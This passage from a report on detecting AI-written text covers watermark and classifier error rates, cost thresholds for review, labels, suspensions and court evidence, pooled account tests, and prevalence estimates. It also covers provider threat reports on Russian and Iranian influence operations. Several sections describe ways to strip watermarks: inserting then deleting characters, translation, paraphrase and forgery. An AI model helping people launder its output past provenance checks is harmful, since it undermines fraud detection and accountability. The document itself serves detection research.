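At the strict threshold, the platform can be almost sure that a flagged message carries the mark, but it still knows very little about whether the message is fraudulent. Of the 50,099 flagged messages, 250 are fraudulent, or 0.5%. At the lax threshold the share is about 0.2%. A perfect detector, with no false positives and no misses, would flag 100,000 messages, of which 500 would be fraudulent, again 0.5%. The rest might be translated letters, product questions and birthday greetings. By controlling the false-positive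 rate, the platform can establish whether the model was involved, but not whether it was misused.

A mark can still be evidence of fraud if fraud is more common in marked messages than elsewhere. Suppose the other 9.9 million messages include another 500 fraudulent ones. Then one message in 10,000 is fraudulent across the whole platform, compared with one in 200 among those flagged at the strict threshold, so a flagged message is about 50 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average message. If fraud were just as common in unmarked messages, a flag would not be evidence of fraud. The platform can find out which case is closer to its own only by testing messages it already knows to be fraudulent and comparing how often they are flagged with how often ordinary messages are.

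### When the odds justify acting

Let $p$ be the probability that a message is misuse, $W$ the cost of acting wrongly against a harmless message, and $M$ the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that follows if the platform leaves misuse alone. Acting causes an expected loss of $(1-p)W$, and not acting causes one of $pM$. The platform should therefore act when

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{W}{M}$$

that is, when the odds of misuse exceed the cost of a wrong action divided by the cost of a miss. The ratios below are invented, and readers who disagree with them can put in their own.

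| Action | What has to be true | Wrong action compared with a miss | Odds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the message to a reviewer | It is fraudulent | 1/500 as costly | 1 to 500 |
| Label the post | The model wrote or edited it | 20 times as costly | 20 to 1 |
| Suspend the account | The sender is committing fraud | 4 times as costly | 4 to 1 |
| Give evidence against a person | The person committed fraud | 100 times as costly | 100 to 1 |

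The same rule applies to a label, but the odds are that a model was involved, not that it was misused. A label needs higher odds than a suspension here because leaving out a label does little harm, while leaving a fraudster's account open may do a lot.

The error budget is the highest false-positive rate at which an action still passes the rule. If the action needs only the model's involvement, the budget follows directly from the odds formula:

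$$F \le \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\, D\, \frac{M}{W}$$

If the action needs fraud, and a share $q$ of the marked messages is fraudulent, the budget is

$$F \le \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\, D \left( q\,\frac{M}{W} - (1-q) \right)$$

ignoring the few unmarked frauds that the detector flags by luck. With $q = 0.5\%$, the bracket is positive only if a miss costs at least 199 times as much as a wrong action. Otherwise no false-positive rate is low enough, not even zero.

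Ready-made thresholds also imply a cost ratio, though users may not notice it. A common method chooses the threshold that maximises Youden's $J$, the detection rate minus the false-positive rate. This minimises expected costs only if $W/M = \pi/(1-\pi)$. When one message in a hundred is machine-written, the method therefore treats a miss as 99 times as serious as a false accusation. Jabarian and Imas calculated such thresholds for each kind of text in their test. At these thresholds, Pangram wrongly flagged 0.75% of human restaurant reviews, and GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of human Amazon reviews. On 9.9 million human messages a day, these rates would produce about 74,000 and 236,000 wrong flags. Jabarian and Imas recommend a higher threshold where false accusations cost more than misses.

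### Ranking messages for human review

Missing a fraud is worse than reviewing a harmless message, which takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and need never come to the sender's attention. Suppose a review costs $1, a missed fraud costs its victims $500 on average, and reviewers recognise every fraud they read. With a detection rate of 80%, the error budget is a false-positive rate of about 1.2%, and the lax threshold falls just within it. The 179,000 reviews at that threshold cost $179,000 and prevent $200,000 of losses.

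The strict threshold is still better. It needs about 50,000 reviews to prevent 125,000 dollars of losses, for a net gain of 75,000 dollars, compared with 21,000 at the lax threshold. Moving from the strict to the lax threshold adds 129,000 reviews, at a dollar each, and finds only 150 more frauds, worth 75,000 dollars. The additional flags therefore fail the cost rule on average, even though the lax threshold's flags as a whole pass it. A platform can avoid this by ranking messages by their odds of fraud and reviewing them in that order until the next review is no longer worth the dollar it costs.

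The ranking can use other evidence. Suppose 60% of the fraudulent flagged messages give new bank details, compared with 0.1% of the harmless ones. Of the 50,099 messages flagged at the strict threshold, about 150 fraudulent and 50 harmless ones would give new bank details, and these 200 should go to the top of the list.

Either tool is good enough for this purpose, including a classifier whose false-positive rate the platform knows only roughly. Jabarian and Imas report a price of 0.16 cents per short passage for Pangram. At that price, checking a day's 10 million messages would cost $16,000. They put the cost of each correctly flagged short AI passage at 0.17 cents, counting only the checks on machine-written text. If 1% of the messages were machine-written, the platform would also pay to check 99 human messages for every machine-written one, and each correct flag would cost about 17 cents.

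### Labelling a post

A false label can publicly embarrass the author, while a missing one leaves readers no worse informed than before. If a false label is assumed to do 20 times as much harm as a missing one, and the detector catches half of the marked posts, the tolerable false-positive rate is about one in 4,000. At the signal strength used above, a watermark detector can meet that rate and still catch half of the marked posts when they are about 240 tokens (180 words) long. On 50-token posts, it would catch only about 3% at the same false-positive rate.

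If 1% of posts are machine-written and a classifier catches 90% of them, the tolerable false-positive rate is about one in 2,200. The commercial version of Pangram may meet this limit on ordinary web pages, where its measured rate was about one in 10,000. The open version flagged 4.5% of old pages in English, about 100 times the limit. Even the commercial tools exceed the limit on some passages of fewer than 50 words.

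The argument for labels is that they inform readers. The Next Web (2026) reports that the European Commission wants people to be able to calibrate their trust and names fraud, impersonation and consumer deception as the risks. The article also quotes Aadit Sheth of The Narrative Company, who argues that audiences should be able to tell whether the words reflect a person's thinking. A watermark alone cannot show that, and Anthropic calls it "not fully conclusive" even as a sign that Claude processed the text. It is enough evidence for a label such as "parts of this text were probably written or edited with Claude", but a platform that wanted to print "misleading" would also need to know the odds of misuse.

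Raising the threshold also avoids flagging most people who used a model lightly. If Claude chose a quarter of the words in a 400-token post, the detector would flag it about 11% of the time at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only about 1% of the time at a rate of one in 4,000. Jabarian and Imas similarly recommend a strict ceiling on false positives in education, so that help with grammar is unlikely to trigger a flag. However, a higher threshold also misses more of the texts written entirely by a model.

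### Suspending an account

A wrongful suspension can cut a trader off from customers, so false positives matter more here than misses. If a wrongful suspension does four times as much harm as leaving a fraudster's account open, the platform needs odds of at least 4 to 1 that an account is fraudulent before suspending it. A watermark alone gives odds of only 1 to 199 at the strict threshold. A better detector cannot raise the odds enough, because the harmless messages really do carry the watermark. The platform needs other evidence that multiplies the odds by about 800.

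In the example above, new bank details multiply the odds by 600, to 3 to 1. That is still too low for suspension, since suspending all 200 senders would punish about 50 harmless ones. The platform might hold the 200 messages until the recipients have confirmed the new details by telephone. If delaying a harmless message does no more harm than letting a fraudulent one through, odds of 1 to 1 are enough. The platform can therefore act on weaker evidence when it uses milder measures that it can undo, and these measures may produce the evidence needed for a suspension.

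A classifier has the same difficulty, and its false positives may fall mostly on people who write formal business letters. Either tool can help decide which accounts to investigate. Several messages from one account may justify stronger action than a single message, but only if the investigation finds deception as well as machine-written text.

### Giving evidence against a person

At a ratio of 100 to 1, a message picked out only because it carried the mark would need other evidence that multiplied the odds of fraud by about 20,000. The detector's result can help a court or disciplinary panel with a narrower question, such as whether a suspect who denies using Claude did use it. This is a realistic use, because Anthropic lists law enforcement and educational organisations among those eligible for its detector.

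The strength of a match as evidence depends heavily on how the investigators found the text. Suppose a company searches a million staff emails for the ten that a leaker wrote with a certain watermarked model, which nobody else there uses. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 and a detection rate of 50%, it would expect ten false matches and five true ones. An employee whose email matched would more likely be innocent than guilty, even though an expert could truthfully testify that only one unmarked email in 100,000 matches. If the investigators had instead tested a single email, and other evidence had already made guilt as likely as innocence, a match would raise the odds of guilt to 50,000 to 1.

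If the claim is only that the model wrote a message found on the platform, the 100-to-1 ratio allows a false-positive rate of about one in 20,000. The platform would still produce about 500 false matches a day. An institution that wanted no more than one a year would need a false-positive rate of about one in 3.6 billion. Under the same assumptions as before, a watermark could reach this rate and still detect 90% of marked texts of about 1,100 tokens. Nobody could confirm the rate by experiment, because that would take about 11 billion unmarked texts without a single error, so the claimed rate would rest on the mathematics and on the software being correct. Forgery also limits how confident anyone can be in a match, whatever the p-value. If one matching text in a thousand carries a forged mark, the odds that the provider's model wrote a matching text cannot exceed 999 to 1.

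A classifier cannot meet a budget of this kind. Its developers can only find its false-positive rate by testing it, and the rate for the accused person's style may be quite different. An investigator could run the classifier on thirty of that person's old letters, but even if it flagged none of them, the true rate could be as high as 10%. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* predicted that watermarks would also be of limited use in high-stakes settings, because they would mainly cover popular models. The main obstacle, however, is that a positive result concerns the wording of a text, while the accusation concerns what a person did.

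### Is any false accusation acceptable?

OpenAI had a text watermark long before it released one. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024), citing the Wall Street Journal, describes almost two years of intense internal debate over it. In an August 2024 update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI described the method as highly accurate, and even effective against local changes such as paraphrasing, but gave three reasons for caution.

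Users could weaken OpenAI's watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it. They could also ask ChatGPT to put a special character between every two words, then delete those characters. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has built a text watermarking method to detect ChatGPT-written content*, an emoji and Microsoft Word's find-and-replace are enough. This trick works against any scheme that derives its choices from the preceding tokens, because deleting the characters changes those tokens and the detector can no longer reconstruct the choices.

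OpenAI also worried that a watermark would stigmatise people who use a model to help them write in a second language. This differs from the bias found in early classifiers because, as Nemecek and colleagues point out, a watermark test checks for a key, not a writing style. People who write unaided in a second language are therefore at no special risk of being flagged. Those who have a model correct or translate their drafts are at risk, and the flag will be technically correct. In *Silent Discrimination*, Xie describes systematic biases of this kind as "digital accents". The study analyses 1,500 essays from an English test for non-native speakers, at three levels of AI assistance, to show how watermarks could disproportionately affect international students who use AI tools.

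OpenAI's remaining reason was that even a low false-positive rate would lead to a "large number of total false positives" across large volumes of text. It contrasted this with signed metadata, which has no false positives. On the invented platform, even the strict threshold wrongly flags about 36,000 messages a year. But the argument is weaker than it may sound, because greater volume increases the total harm without making any single flag less reliable. At a constant base rate, correct flags grow as fast as false ones, so 99.8% of flags are correct whether the platform checks 10 million messages or 10 billion.

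People who reject every false accusation can reply that the harm falls on individuals, who gain nothing from the platform's good average. Two recent university cases show how much an accusation can harm a student, whatever evidence prompted it. *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* (Wallace, 2026) reports on a Houston student who received an F for allegedly AI-generated work and had to appeal to get the decision overturned. *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (Reason, 2026) covers a student who went to court. The claim of wrongful discipline is so far unproven, but the student cannot pursue it under a pseudonym, so suing may permanently link the student's name to the accusation.

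Evasion strengthens their case. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* points out that someone can have Claude write an entire text, swap a few words for synonyms and pass the test, while a person who put real thought into a text and used Claude for the phrasing may fail it. If four fifths of the platform's 500 fraudulent messages moved to an unmarked model, the share of fraud among flagged messages would fall from one in 200 to about one in 1,000, even though the detector's error rates would stay the same.

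On the other side, no method of finding fraud, including human judgement, avoids false accusations entirely, and a detector can rule them out only if its threshold is set to flag nothing. Undetected fraud also harms individuals without their consent. Signed metadata helps little with ordinary messages because it rarely survives copying and pasting. The public has seemed willing to accept some risk. Willison quotes the Wall Street Journal's report of a survey that OpenAI commissioned in April 2023, in which people worldwide supported an AI detection tool by four to one. Many ChatGPT users nevertheless expected such tools to lead to false accusations, so support for detection in general does not imply consent to punishment based solely on a detector's result.

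When European law required marking in 2026, OpenAI introduced a watermark but restricted who could test for it. The company still describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations", and Rijo reports that it kept its detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". The restriction limits who could turn a flag into an accusation, but someone accused by an approved organisation may be unable to run the test.

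Much of the disagreement disappears once an institution separates flags from accusations. A review queue that allowed no false flags would protect nobody from punishment and would leave frauds undiscovered. But an institution can reasonably refuse to punish anyone on a detector's result alone, and on the invented platform the cost rule requires this for suspensions and for evidence against a person.

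The objectors are right that the cost rule leaves out who bears the errors. Under the rule, 99 wrong flags a day count as the same loss whether they fall on 99 different people each day or on the same 99 people every day. Repeated errors are quite possible with a fixed key and shared templates. For example, a small firm whose standard notice happens to match the key could have its emails held week after week. A platform can guard against this by limiting wrong flags per sender as well as overall, and by exempting a template once a reviewer has cleared it.

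## Evidence from many texts: accounts, campaigns and whole platforms

Fraud and disinformation usually involve more than one text. An investigator may have every post from one account, or thousands of messages that share a link. More text can make the evidence much stronger, but not if the investigator tests each text separately and waits for one to be flagged.

Suppose a platform runs a watermark detector with a false-positive rate of 1% on an account's last 200 posts, and the owner wrote all of them unaided. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one flag is

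$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87$$

This is the same problem as trying many keys on one text. For an account this active, a single flagged post is hardly evidence, since the detector will flag two on average. Seven or more flags would be worth investigating, because only about 0.4% of such accounts would have that many.

### One test for the whole account

Counting flags wastes information, because a post that just misses the threshold counts the same as one with no trace of the watermark. The platform can instead add up the token scores from all the posts and test the total once. For Gumbel-max and textGrain, the total over $N$ tokens written without the key follows a Gamma distribution, as it does for a single text, but with a larger $N$. The false-positive rate then applies to the account as a whole, however many posts it has.

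If the 200 posts have 50 tokens each, the expected total score without a watermark is 10,000, with a standard deviation of 100. The threshold for a false-positive rate of one in a million is about 10,480. At the signal strength that fits OpenAI's psychology figures, an account that posted only watermarked text would score about 12,240.

Much less text is enough. Fifteen such posts contain 750 tokens, and pooling them detects the watermark about 90% of the time at a false positive rate of one in a million. At the same rate, a test on a single post has about a one in a thousand chance of detecting it. A platform could run the pooled test on a million accounts and expect one false flag.

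Pooling works best when the model wrote most of the posts. If it wrote a quarter of the 200, the pooled test detects the watermark about 80% of the time at a false-positive rate of one in a million. If it wrote only 20, the average pooled score is 2.2 standard deviations above the mean for unwatermarked text, which is below even the 1% threshold, because the other 180 posts add noise but no signal. Counting flagged posts does about as well in that case.

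A classifier's errors don't average out across an account. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of human posts overall, but 20% of those by an accountant who writes very formally. Her 200 posts would produce about 40 flags, and a calculation that assumed independent errors at the 1% rate would make her innocence look almost impossible. The developers would have to measure the false-positive rate on whole accounts instead of single posts. By the $3/n$ rule, they would need to test about 300 human accounts, with none falsely flagged, to show that the rate is below 1%.

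### Posts that repeat themselves

The pooled watermark test also assumes that token scores are independent, but many accounts break this assumption by ending every post with the same slogan, signature or set of hashtags.

Suppose each of the 200 human posts contains the same ten-token slogan, and the platform uses a green-list watermark. If seven of the slogan's tokens are green, the slogan gives the account 1,400 green tokens instead of the expected 1,000. Those 400 extra tokens are enough to flag the account, because the one-in-a-million threshold is only about 240 above the expected total of 5,000. Across all possible colourings, about one key in five would flag this account, even though the stated false-positive rate is one in a million.

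Detectors already discard such repeats within a single text, and here they must do so across the whole account. Ye (2026), in *Prevalence Bounds for Edited Watermarked Text*, removes repeats only within each document and warns that wording shared between documents under one key can still break independence. In a test on 12,000 human web pages, the scores did not clearly depart from the calculated distribution. But randomly chosen web pages share far less wording than the posts of one account or the invoices of one company.

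Removing repeats matters even more when the investigator pools several accounts. If 100 accounts publish the same watermarked post, the wording is evidence about only one text. The copying may be better evidence of coordination than the watermark, and investigators can detect it without a key.

### Choosing posts after seeing their scores

An investigator who drops the posts that look human and pools the rest invalidates the test. If she takes the 100 highest-scoring posts from an account with 200 human ones, their pooled score will be about 8 standard deviations above the mean. Had she picked the posts before seeing their scores, a result that high would happen by chance less than once in a trillion tries.

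He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Simultaneous Inference for Watermark Proportions in LLM-Generated Text*, offer a way to choose after looking. Their method gives a lower limit on the share of tokens in a selection that still carry the mark, and the limits hold for every possible selection at once. It works in three steps:

1. Transform each token's score so that, without the key, it is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size.
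2. Use only the sizes to learn where marked tokens seem to cluster, and give tokens in those places more weight. The signs remain unused, so they can still serve as an honest test.
3. For any selection, find the largest part of it whose signs could still be due to chance. The remaining tokens count as marked.

Because the limits cover all selections together, the investigator can change her selection as often as she likes, but she gets a more cautious limit than she would for a passage fixed in advance. He et al. built their example from a 5,454-token report on a database failure, with 2,095 tokens in sections that a model wrote and then lightly revised. The investigator could also apply the method to an account's posts joined end to end, if she removed repeats first.

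A related method estimates the marked share of a single text instead of setting a lower limit on it. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with labelling each token as marked or unmarked and averaging the labels. Labelling did worse because deciding which tokens are marked is harder than estimating their share. According to Ye, the paper also showed that green-list colours alone can't determine the share. A text with 60% green tokens may consist entirely of weakly marked tokens, or contain fewer but strongly marked ones among unmarked text.

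### How much of a platform is machine-written?

Someone who only wants to know how much watermarked text is in circulation doesn't need to be right about any single message. If a share $\lambda$ of the messages carries the mark, the detector flags a share

$$q = \lambda D + (1-\lambda)F$$

where $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false-positive rate. Solving for $\lambda$ gives the prevalence correction:

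$$\lambda = \frac{q - F}{D - F}$$

Epidemiologists have used it since Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose the detector flags 3% of 10 million messages, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%. The estimated share of marked messages is then 2.5%, or about 253,000 messages. About 97,000 of the 300,000 flags are wrong, which would be intolerable if each led to a suspension. They don't distort the estimate as long as the two rates are accurate, because the formula subtracts the expected false positives.

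| False-positive rate | Detection rate | Estimated share when 3% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 80% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 40% | 5.1% |
| 2% | 40% | 2.6% |

If the false-positive rate is really 2%, the true share is about half the estimate. Checking more messages does not correct this error. With 10 million messages, random variation shifts the estimate by about 0.01 percentage points, while the mistaken false-positive rate shifts it by more than 1 percentage point.

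This is a serious problem for classifiers. The open Pangram model's false-positive rate was 1% on benchmark text but 28.5% on the old bilingual web pages that Visokay and colleagues tested. With the benchmark rates, including a detection rate of about 72%, the formula would estimate that 39% of those pages were machine-written, at a time when hardly any were. With 28.5% as the false-positive rate, it correctly gives zero. Researchers who track machine text over time can therefore use old pages as a baseline, but those pages must be similar to the new ones, including in template and language.

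### A watermark that only works in bulk

If the aim is only to estimate what share of texts came from a model, the watermark doesn't have to be strong enough to identify any single text. In *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, Han and Hashimoto (2026) deliberately designed one that is too weak to do so. They point out that users who dislike being tracked respond to precise watermarks by paraphrasing their texts, which removes most of the signal.

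The idea comes from a survey technique called randomised response. A researcher asking people whether they have used illegal drugs has each person use a random device that sometimes changes the answer. No single answer is incriminating, but the researcher can correct the total because they know how often the device changes answers.

The watermark labels each complete response green or red, with equal probability, using a hash of the key and the response. The software sends green responses to the user, but sends a red one only with probability $e^{-\varepsilon}$ and otherwise generates a new response. A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy.

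At $\varepsilon = 1$, the software keeps 37% of red responses, so about 73% of watermarked texts are green, compared with 50% of all others. The estimated share of watermarked texts is then

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\text{green share} - 0.50}{0.73 - 0.50}$$

This is the prevalence correction with a false-positive rate of 50%. A green text raises the odds that the model wrote it by less than half, which is far too weak as evidence to incriminate an innocent writer.

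Han and Hashimoto tested their estimator on pools of 2,000 short web texts, of which the model had watermarked 10% to 90%. At $\varepsilon = 1$, nine estimates in ten fell within about 7 percentage points of the truth. That is precise enough to distinguish 20% from 40%, but too imprecise to measure a share of 1%. By the same arithmetic, a platform with 10 million independent messages could estimate a share of 1% to within about 0.13 points. The extra computing is modest, since the software generates about 1.5 responses for each one it sends.

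Editing is the main weakness, because changing a single word gives the text a new hash that is as likely to be red as green, so the estimate misses the edited response. Repeated messages can also distort the estimate. If nobody on a platform used the model, but 10% of all messages were one identical form letter that the key coloured green, 55% of messages would be green and the estimate would be about 22% instead of zero.

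The privacy also depends on the key-holder not grouping texts by author. Someone who published 200 watermarked responses would have about 146 green ones instead of 100, far more than chance would produce. Han and Hashimoto acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover a person who uses the model repeatedly.

### When nobody knows how much users edited

The prevalence correction needs a detection rate, and for ordinary watermarks that rate depends on how heavily people edit. Ye therefore gives a range. At one end, the detector finds every text from the watermarked model. At the other, it finds only the share it would find under the heaviest editing the analyst is willing to assume.

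Take 200-token texts with a Gumbel-max mark, tested at a false-positive rate of 5%. Assume that at least 30% of the tokens keep their link to the key, that nobody swaps single words while leaving the words before them alone, and that the model never gave any word a probability above 80%. Ye calculates that the detection rate is then at least 43%. If the detector flags 15% of the texts, the share from the model lies between

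$$\frac{0.15-0.05}{1-0.05} \approx 11\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.15-0.05}{0.43-0.05} \approx 26\%$$

before any allowance for random variation. The lower end needs only a correct false-positive rate. Without some assumption about editing there is no upper end short of 100%, because a heavily rewritten text looks the same to the detector as a human one.

If an editor replaces one word and leaves the preceding ones alone, the detector scores the replacement using the same keyed numbers that selected the original word. The replacement was not selected, so its score tends to be lower than that of a word written without the key. A text with such replacements can therefore look less watermarked than human writing. Earlier work missed this effect, which is why replaced words need their own assumption.

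Ye tested the method on collections of 2,000 documents, 20% of which came from one of two small models and were then randomly edited. The estimated range was typically about 14% to 38%, and it contained the true share in every trial. A regulator could use such a range to rule out that half of a platform's posts come from one provider, but not to tell 20% from 30%.

Stricter thresholds don't help here. In a simulation with heavily edited 50-token texts and a true share of 20%, the upper end was 45% at a false-positive rate of 5%, and 32% at a rate of 40%. The lax threshold did better because it left a wider gap between the detection rate and the false-positive rate, and the formula divides by that gap.

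An error in the false-positive rate is more dangerous in a large collection. Ye simulated human texts whose p-values departed from the calculated distribution by up to one percentage point. With 2,000 documents, the range almost always contained the true share because it was wide enough to cover the error. With 100,000, it contained a true share of 20% in only 26% of trials and never contained a true share of 5%.

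Measuring the rates on separate human texts under the same key protects against this but widens the range. The next table gives the average range for 100,000 documents in simulations where the calculated rate was correct.

| Source of the false-positive rate | True share 5% | True share 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 3.4–6.1% | 17.0–21.5% |
| 40,000 human texts | 2.2–7.4% | 15.3–22.7% |
| 4,000 human texts | 0.4–9.5% | 12.9–24.7% |

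Neither version is reliable against people who try to defeat it. Deliberate paraphrasing can leave the true share above the range's upper end, and forged marks can leave it below the lower end. The true share can also exceed the upper end for code and templates, because they allow so little variation in wording. The method computes a p-value for every document, so whoever holds the key could still use these values to single people out. Ye recommends publishing only the range for the whole collection, together with the assumptions behind it.

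### Counting without a watermark

Most machine-generated text in circulation carries no watermark that an outside researcher can test for. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), Liang, Izzo and colleagues developed a method for such text and applied it to peer reviews of papers submitted to AI conferences. They avoided classifying individual reviews because detectors had proved unstable.

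They gave a language model the conference's own instructions for reviewers and had it write a set of reviews. From these and from older human reviews, they estimated how often each group uses each word. If $P(x)$ is the probability of a review $x$ under the human word frequencies and $Q(x)$ under the machine ones, they chose the machine share $\alpha$ that best explains the whole collection:

$$\hat\alpha = \arg\max_{\alpha}\sum_i \log\big[(1-\alpha)P(x_i) + \alpha\, Q(x_i)\big]$$

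They checked the method on mixtures whose machine share they knew.

In an invented example, the word "meticulous" appears in 0.1% of human reviews, 3% of machine reviews and 0.6% of new ones. The machine share of the new reviews is then about $(0.6-0.1)/(3-0.1)$, or 17%. This is the prevalence correction with a word in place of a detector, and it has the same weakness. If human reviewers have since picked up the word from chatbots and now use it in 0.3% of their own reviews, the true share is only 11%. Using many words reduces random error, but doesn't help if people have adopted most of them. For spam or product reviews, the machine sample may also differ from the machine text actually posted, because nobody knows what instructions the spammers gave their models.

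### What exposed real campaigns

Even an accurate estimate of how much text is machine-generated doesn't show who is behind a campaign. OpenAI's threat reports describe several operations in enough detail to consider what a text detector would have contributed.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) comes closest to describing an investigation that started from machine-generated text. The company was investigating AI-generated social media posts when it came across the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel whose "sovereignty index" flattered Russia. The people promoting it wrote their prompts in Russian, hid their location with VPNs, and told ChatGPT to remove any language clues that they were Russian.

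A detector could have helped to find the posts, which appeared on five platforms. It would have been nearly useless on the institute's website, because OpenAI's models had written none of the articles there. Of 36 articles that the company sampled, 34 were copies of texts published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. A watermark test on a stolen Cambridge University Press article would correctly have found no mark, but a web search for the same sentences exposed the theft. Another clue was a mistranslation. An article on Germany called the country's traffic-light coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the word for traffic light in Russian and some other Slavic languages.

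In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns. The Russian one ran a research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. A perfect detector would have correctly classified that work as human-written.

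The operators used ChatGPT to forge leaked documents and to write scripts for fake recordings, some of which spread widely enough to draw official denials. A watermark in those documents would have been valuable evidence of forgery, because a real leaked memo from 2019 can't contain wording from a 2026 model. But once someone reads a script aloud, a detector has to work from a transcript, and the watermark in a photographed document has to survive retyping or text recognition.

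The most incriminating texts were internal reports that never reached the public. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) reports that the Russian operatives used the chatbot to update their bosses, and that these updates provided information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. According to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the operatives used ChatGPT mainly for such reports, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models. Only the provider could have seen these reports, and it knew without a detector that its own model had written them.

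The Iranian campaign would have been a better target for a detector. Its operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. They used ChatGPT to improve long articles and write pitches to editors. Long articles contain many tokens, so an editor with a detector might well have found a watermark if there had been one. But an honest freelancer who used a chatbot to polish his English would have produced the same positive result. The result also would not have linked the seven names, because ChatGPT's mark does not identify the account. Pooling the articles could show that a model had helped with them, but not that one group had commissioned them all. OpenAI could make that connection from the operators' accounts, which used mostly Persian prompts and appeared to originate in Iran.

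In fraud cases, the text may consist of private chats. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia, using both manual prompts and an automated chatbot. Each message is short, but a victim could test many together. Forty watermarked messages of 20 tokens make 800 tokens, enough for a detection rate of about 94% at a false-positive rate of one in a million, again assuming the watermark is as strong as in OpenAI's psychology text. If the victim believed he was writing to a woman who typed her own replies, a detection would be a reason to stop sending money. It would not prove fraud, since she might be using a chatbot to translate.

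In one case in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the operators asked for code to automate logins on several platforms and had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they avoided detection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that such groups seldom use only one platform and sometimes use several companies' models. Each company's watermark then covers only part of the campaign.

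These cases are a biased sample, because OpenAI can only report what it found, and it looks mainly at its own accounts. Campaigns that ran on open-weight models would leave no such account records, and a classifier may be the only tool that finds their text. The reports therefore show that account records were far more informative than text detectors in the cases where a provider had them, but not that text detectors are useless against campaigns.

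### Searching the provider's own records

A provider that keeps what its models write can also search those records for a suspicious text that someone else has found, with no watermark and no classifier. One simple design works like this:

1. Cut every response into overlapping runs of, say, eight tokens, and store a hash of each run with the account and the time.
2. Cut the suspicious text in the same way and look up its hashes.
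3. Ignore runs that occur in many people's responses, and count how many of the rest match a single response.

A 200-token email has 193 such runs. If someone replaces 10% of its tokens at random, about 83 runs survive, and if they replace 25%, about 19 do. An email would be unlikely to share 19 rare phrases with one stored response by chance. Replacing 25% of the tokens hides most texts from OpenAI's watermark detector, even when they are twice as long. Matching also works on code and other predictable text, as long as some of the phrases are rare. A complete paraphrase would defeat this design, so the provider would need a search that compares meaning, which makes accidental matches more likely.

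Matching produces its own false positives, and nobody can calculate their rate from a key. "Please find attached the invoice for" will match thousands of accounts. If a company asks a chatbot to correct its standard letter, its own wording goes into the store, and its later emails that use the letter will match. If the text was public before the model produced it, the model was probably repeating it. The user's prompt, if the provider kept it, shows whether the model wrote the letter or only corrected it.

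Matching a text against stored responses has a major advantage over an ordinary watermark because it identifies the account that generated the text. This also makes it very intrusive. To trace a few fraudsters, the provider has to keep everyone's responses, including those about an illness, a divorce or a grievance against an employer. Storing hashes instead of text reduces the harm from a leak but doesn't remove it, because anyone with access could still test a guessed sentence and find out who generated it. A government could use the same search to find the author of a protest leaflet.

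For general-purpose chatbots, Puccetti treats logging as a possible complement to watermarks and metadata, not a replacement. He sees a clearer role for it in schools, where pupils would use a closed system and their tutors could read the logs, because everyone there can know in advance who will see what.

A provider could limit the intrusion by deleting records after a fixed time or by searching only accounts it already suspects, but both limits would reduce the evidence available. The Iranian articles appeared over fifteen months, so a provider that deleted everything after 30 days could have matched only the most recent ones. Searching only suspected accounts would protect nearly all users, but the provider would need some other reason to suspect an account, because a watermark found in a set of fraudulent emails would not identify which accounts to search.

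## Who can check a stated error rate

Only a provider can search its own records, and usually only it can measure how often its watermark detector is wrong. Anyone else who relies on a stated error rate needs to know where the rate came from.

### Where an error rate comes from

Developers of a watermark can derive its false-positive rate mathematically. OpenAI's researchers have published the method behind textGrain, so any statistician can check that 200 tokens written without the key score above 234 only 1% of the time. A computer has checked the proofs for Mistral's TextOrca. But a derivation covers only the method, and the company's software may contain a bug, or its key may happen to match a common legal notice.

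The owner can find such faults by running the finished detector on human-written texts and counting the flags. Other people then have to trust that the owner chose the texts fairly and reported every run. The strongest evidence comes from outsiders who repeat the test with the same detector on texts they choose themselves.

| Tool | Derived rate | Owner's published figures | Test by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
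| OpenAI's text watermark | Yes | Detection rates at a "target" of 1% false positives | Approved applicants only |
| Claude's text watermark | For the general method only | None on its support page | Eligible organisations only |
| Gemini's text watermark | For the general method only | No calibration of the deployed detector | Open-source version only |
| Commercial classifiers | No | Yes, such as Turnitin's 1% | Yes, several studies |
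| Free classifiers | No | Varies | Anyone |

Watermarks have a stronger theoretical basis, but outsiders have tested classifiers far more. Fairoze, Garg and Jha, who designed a watermark that anyone can check, argue that detectors such as GPTZero come with no guarantee and will make more errors as models improve. But Jabarian and Imas were able to measure GPTZero's false-positive rate on passages they chose themselves. Nobody has published a comparable test of Claude's or Gemini's deployed text detector.

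A reproduced error rate applies only to the version of the classifier that was tested. The seller can retrain the classifier at any time, so a buyer should record the version number and repeat the test after each update.

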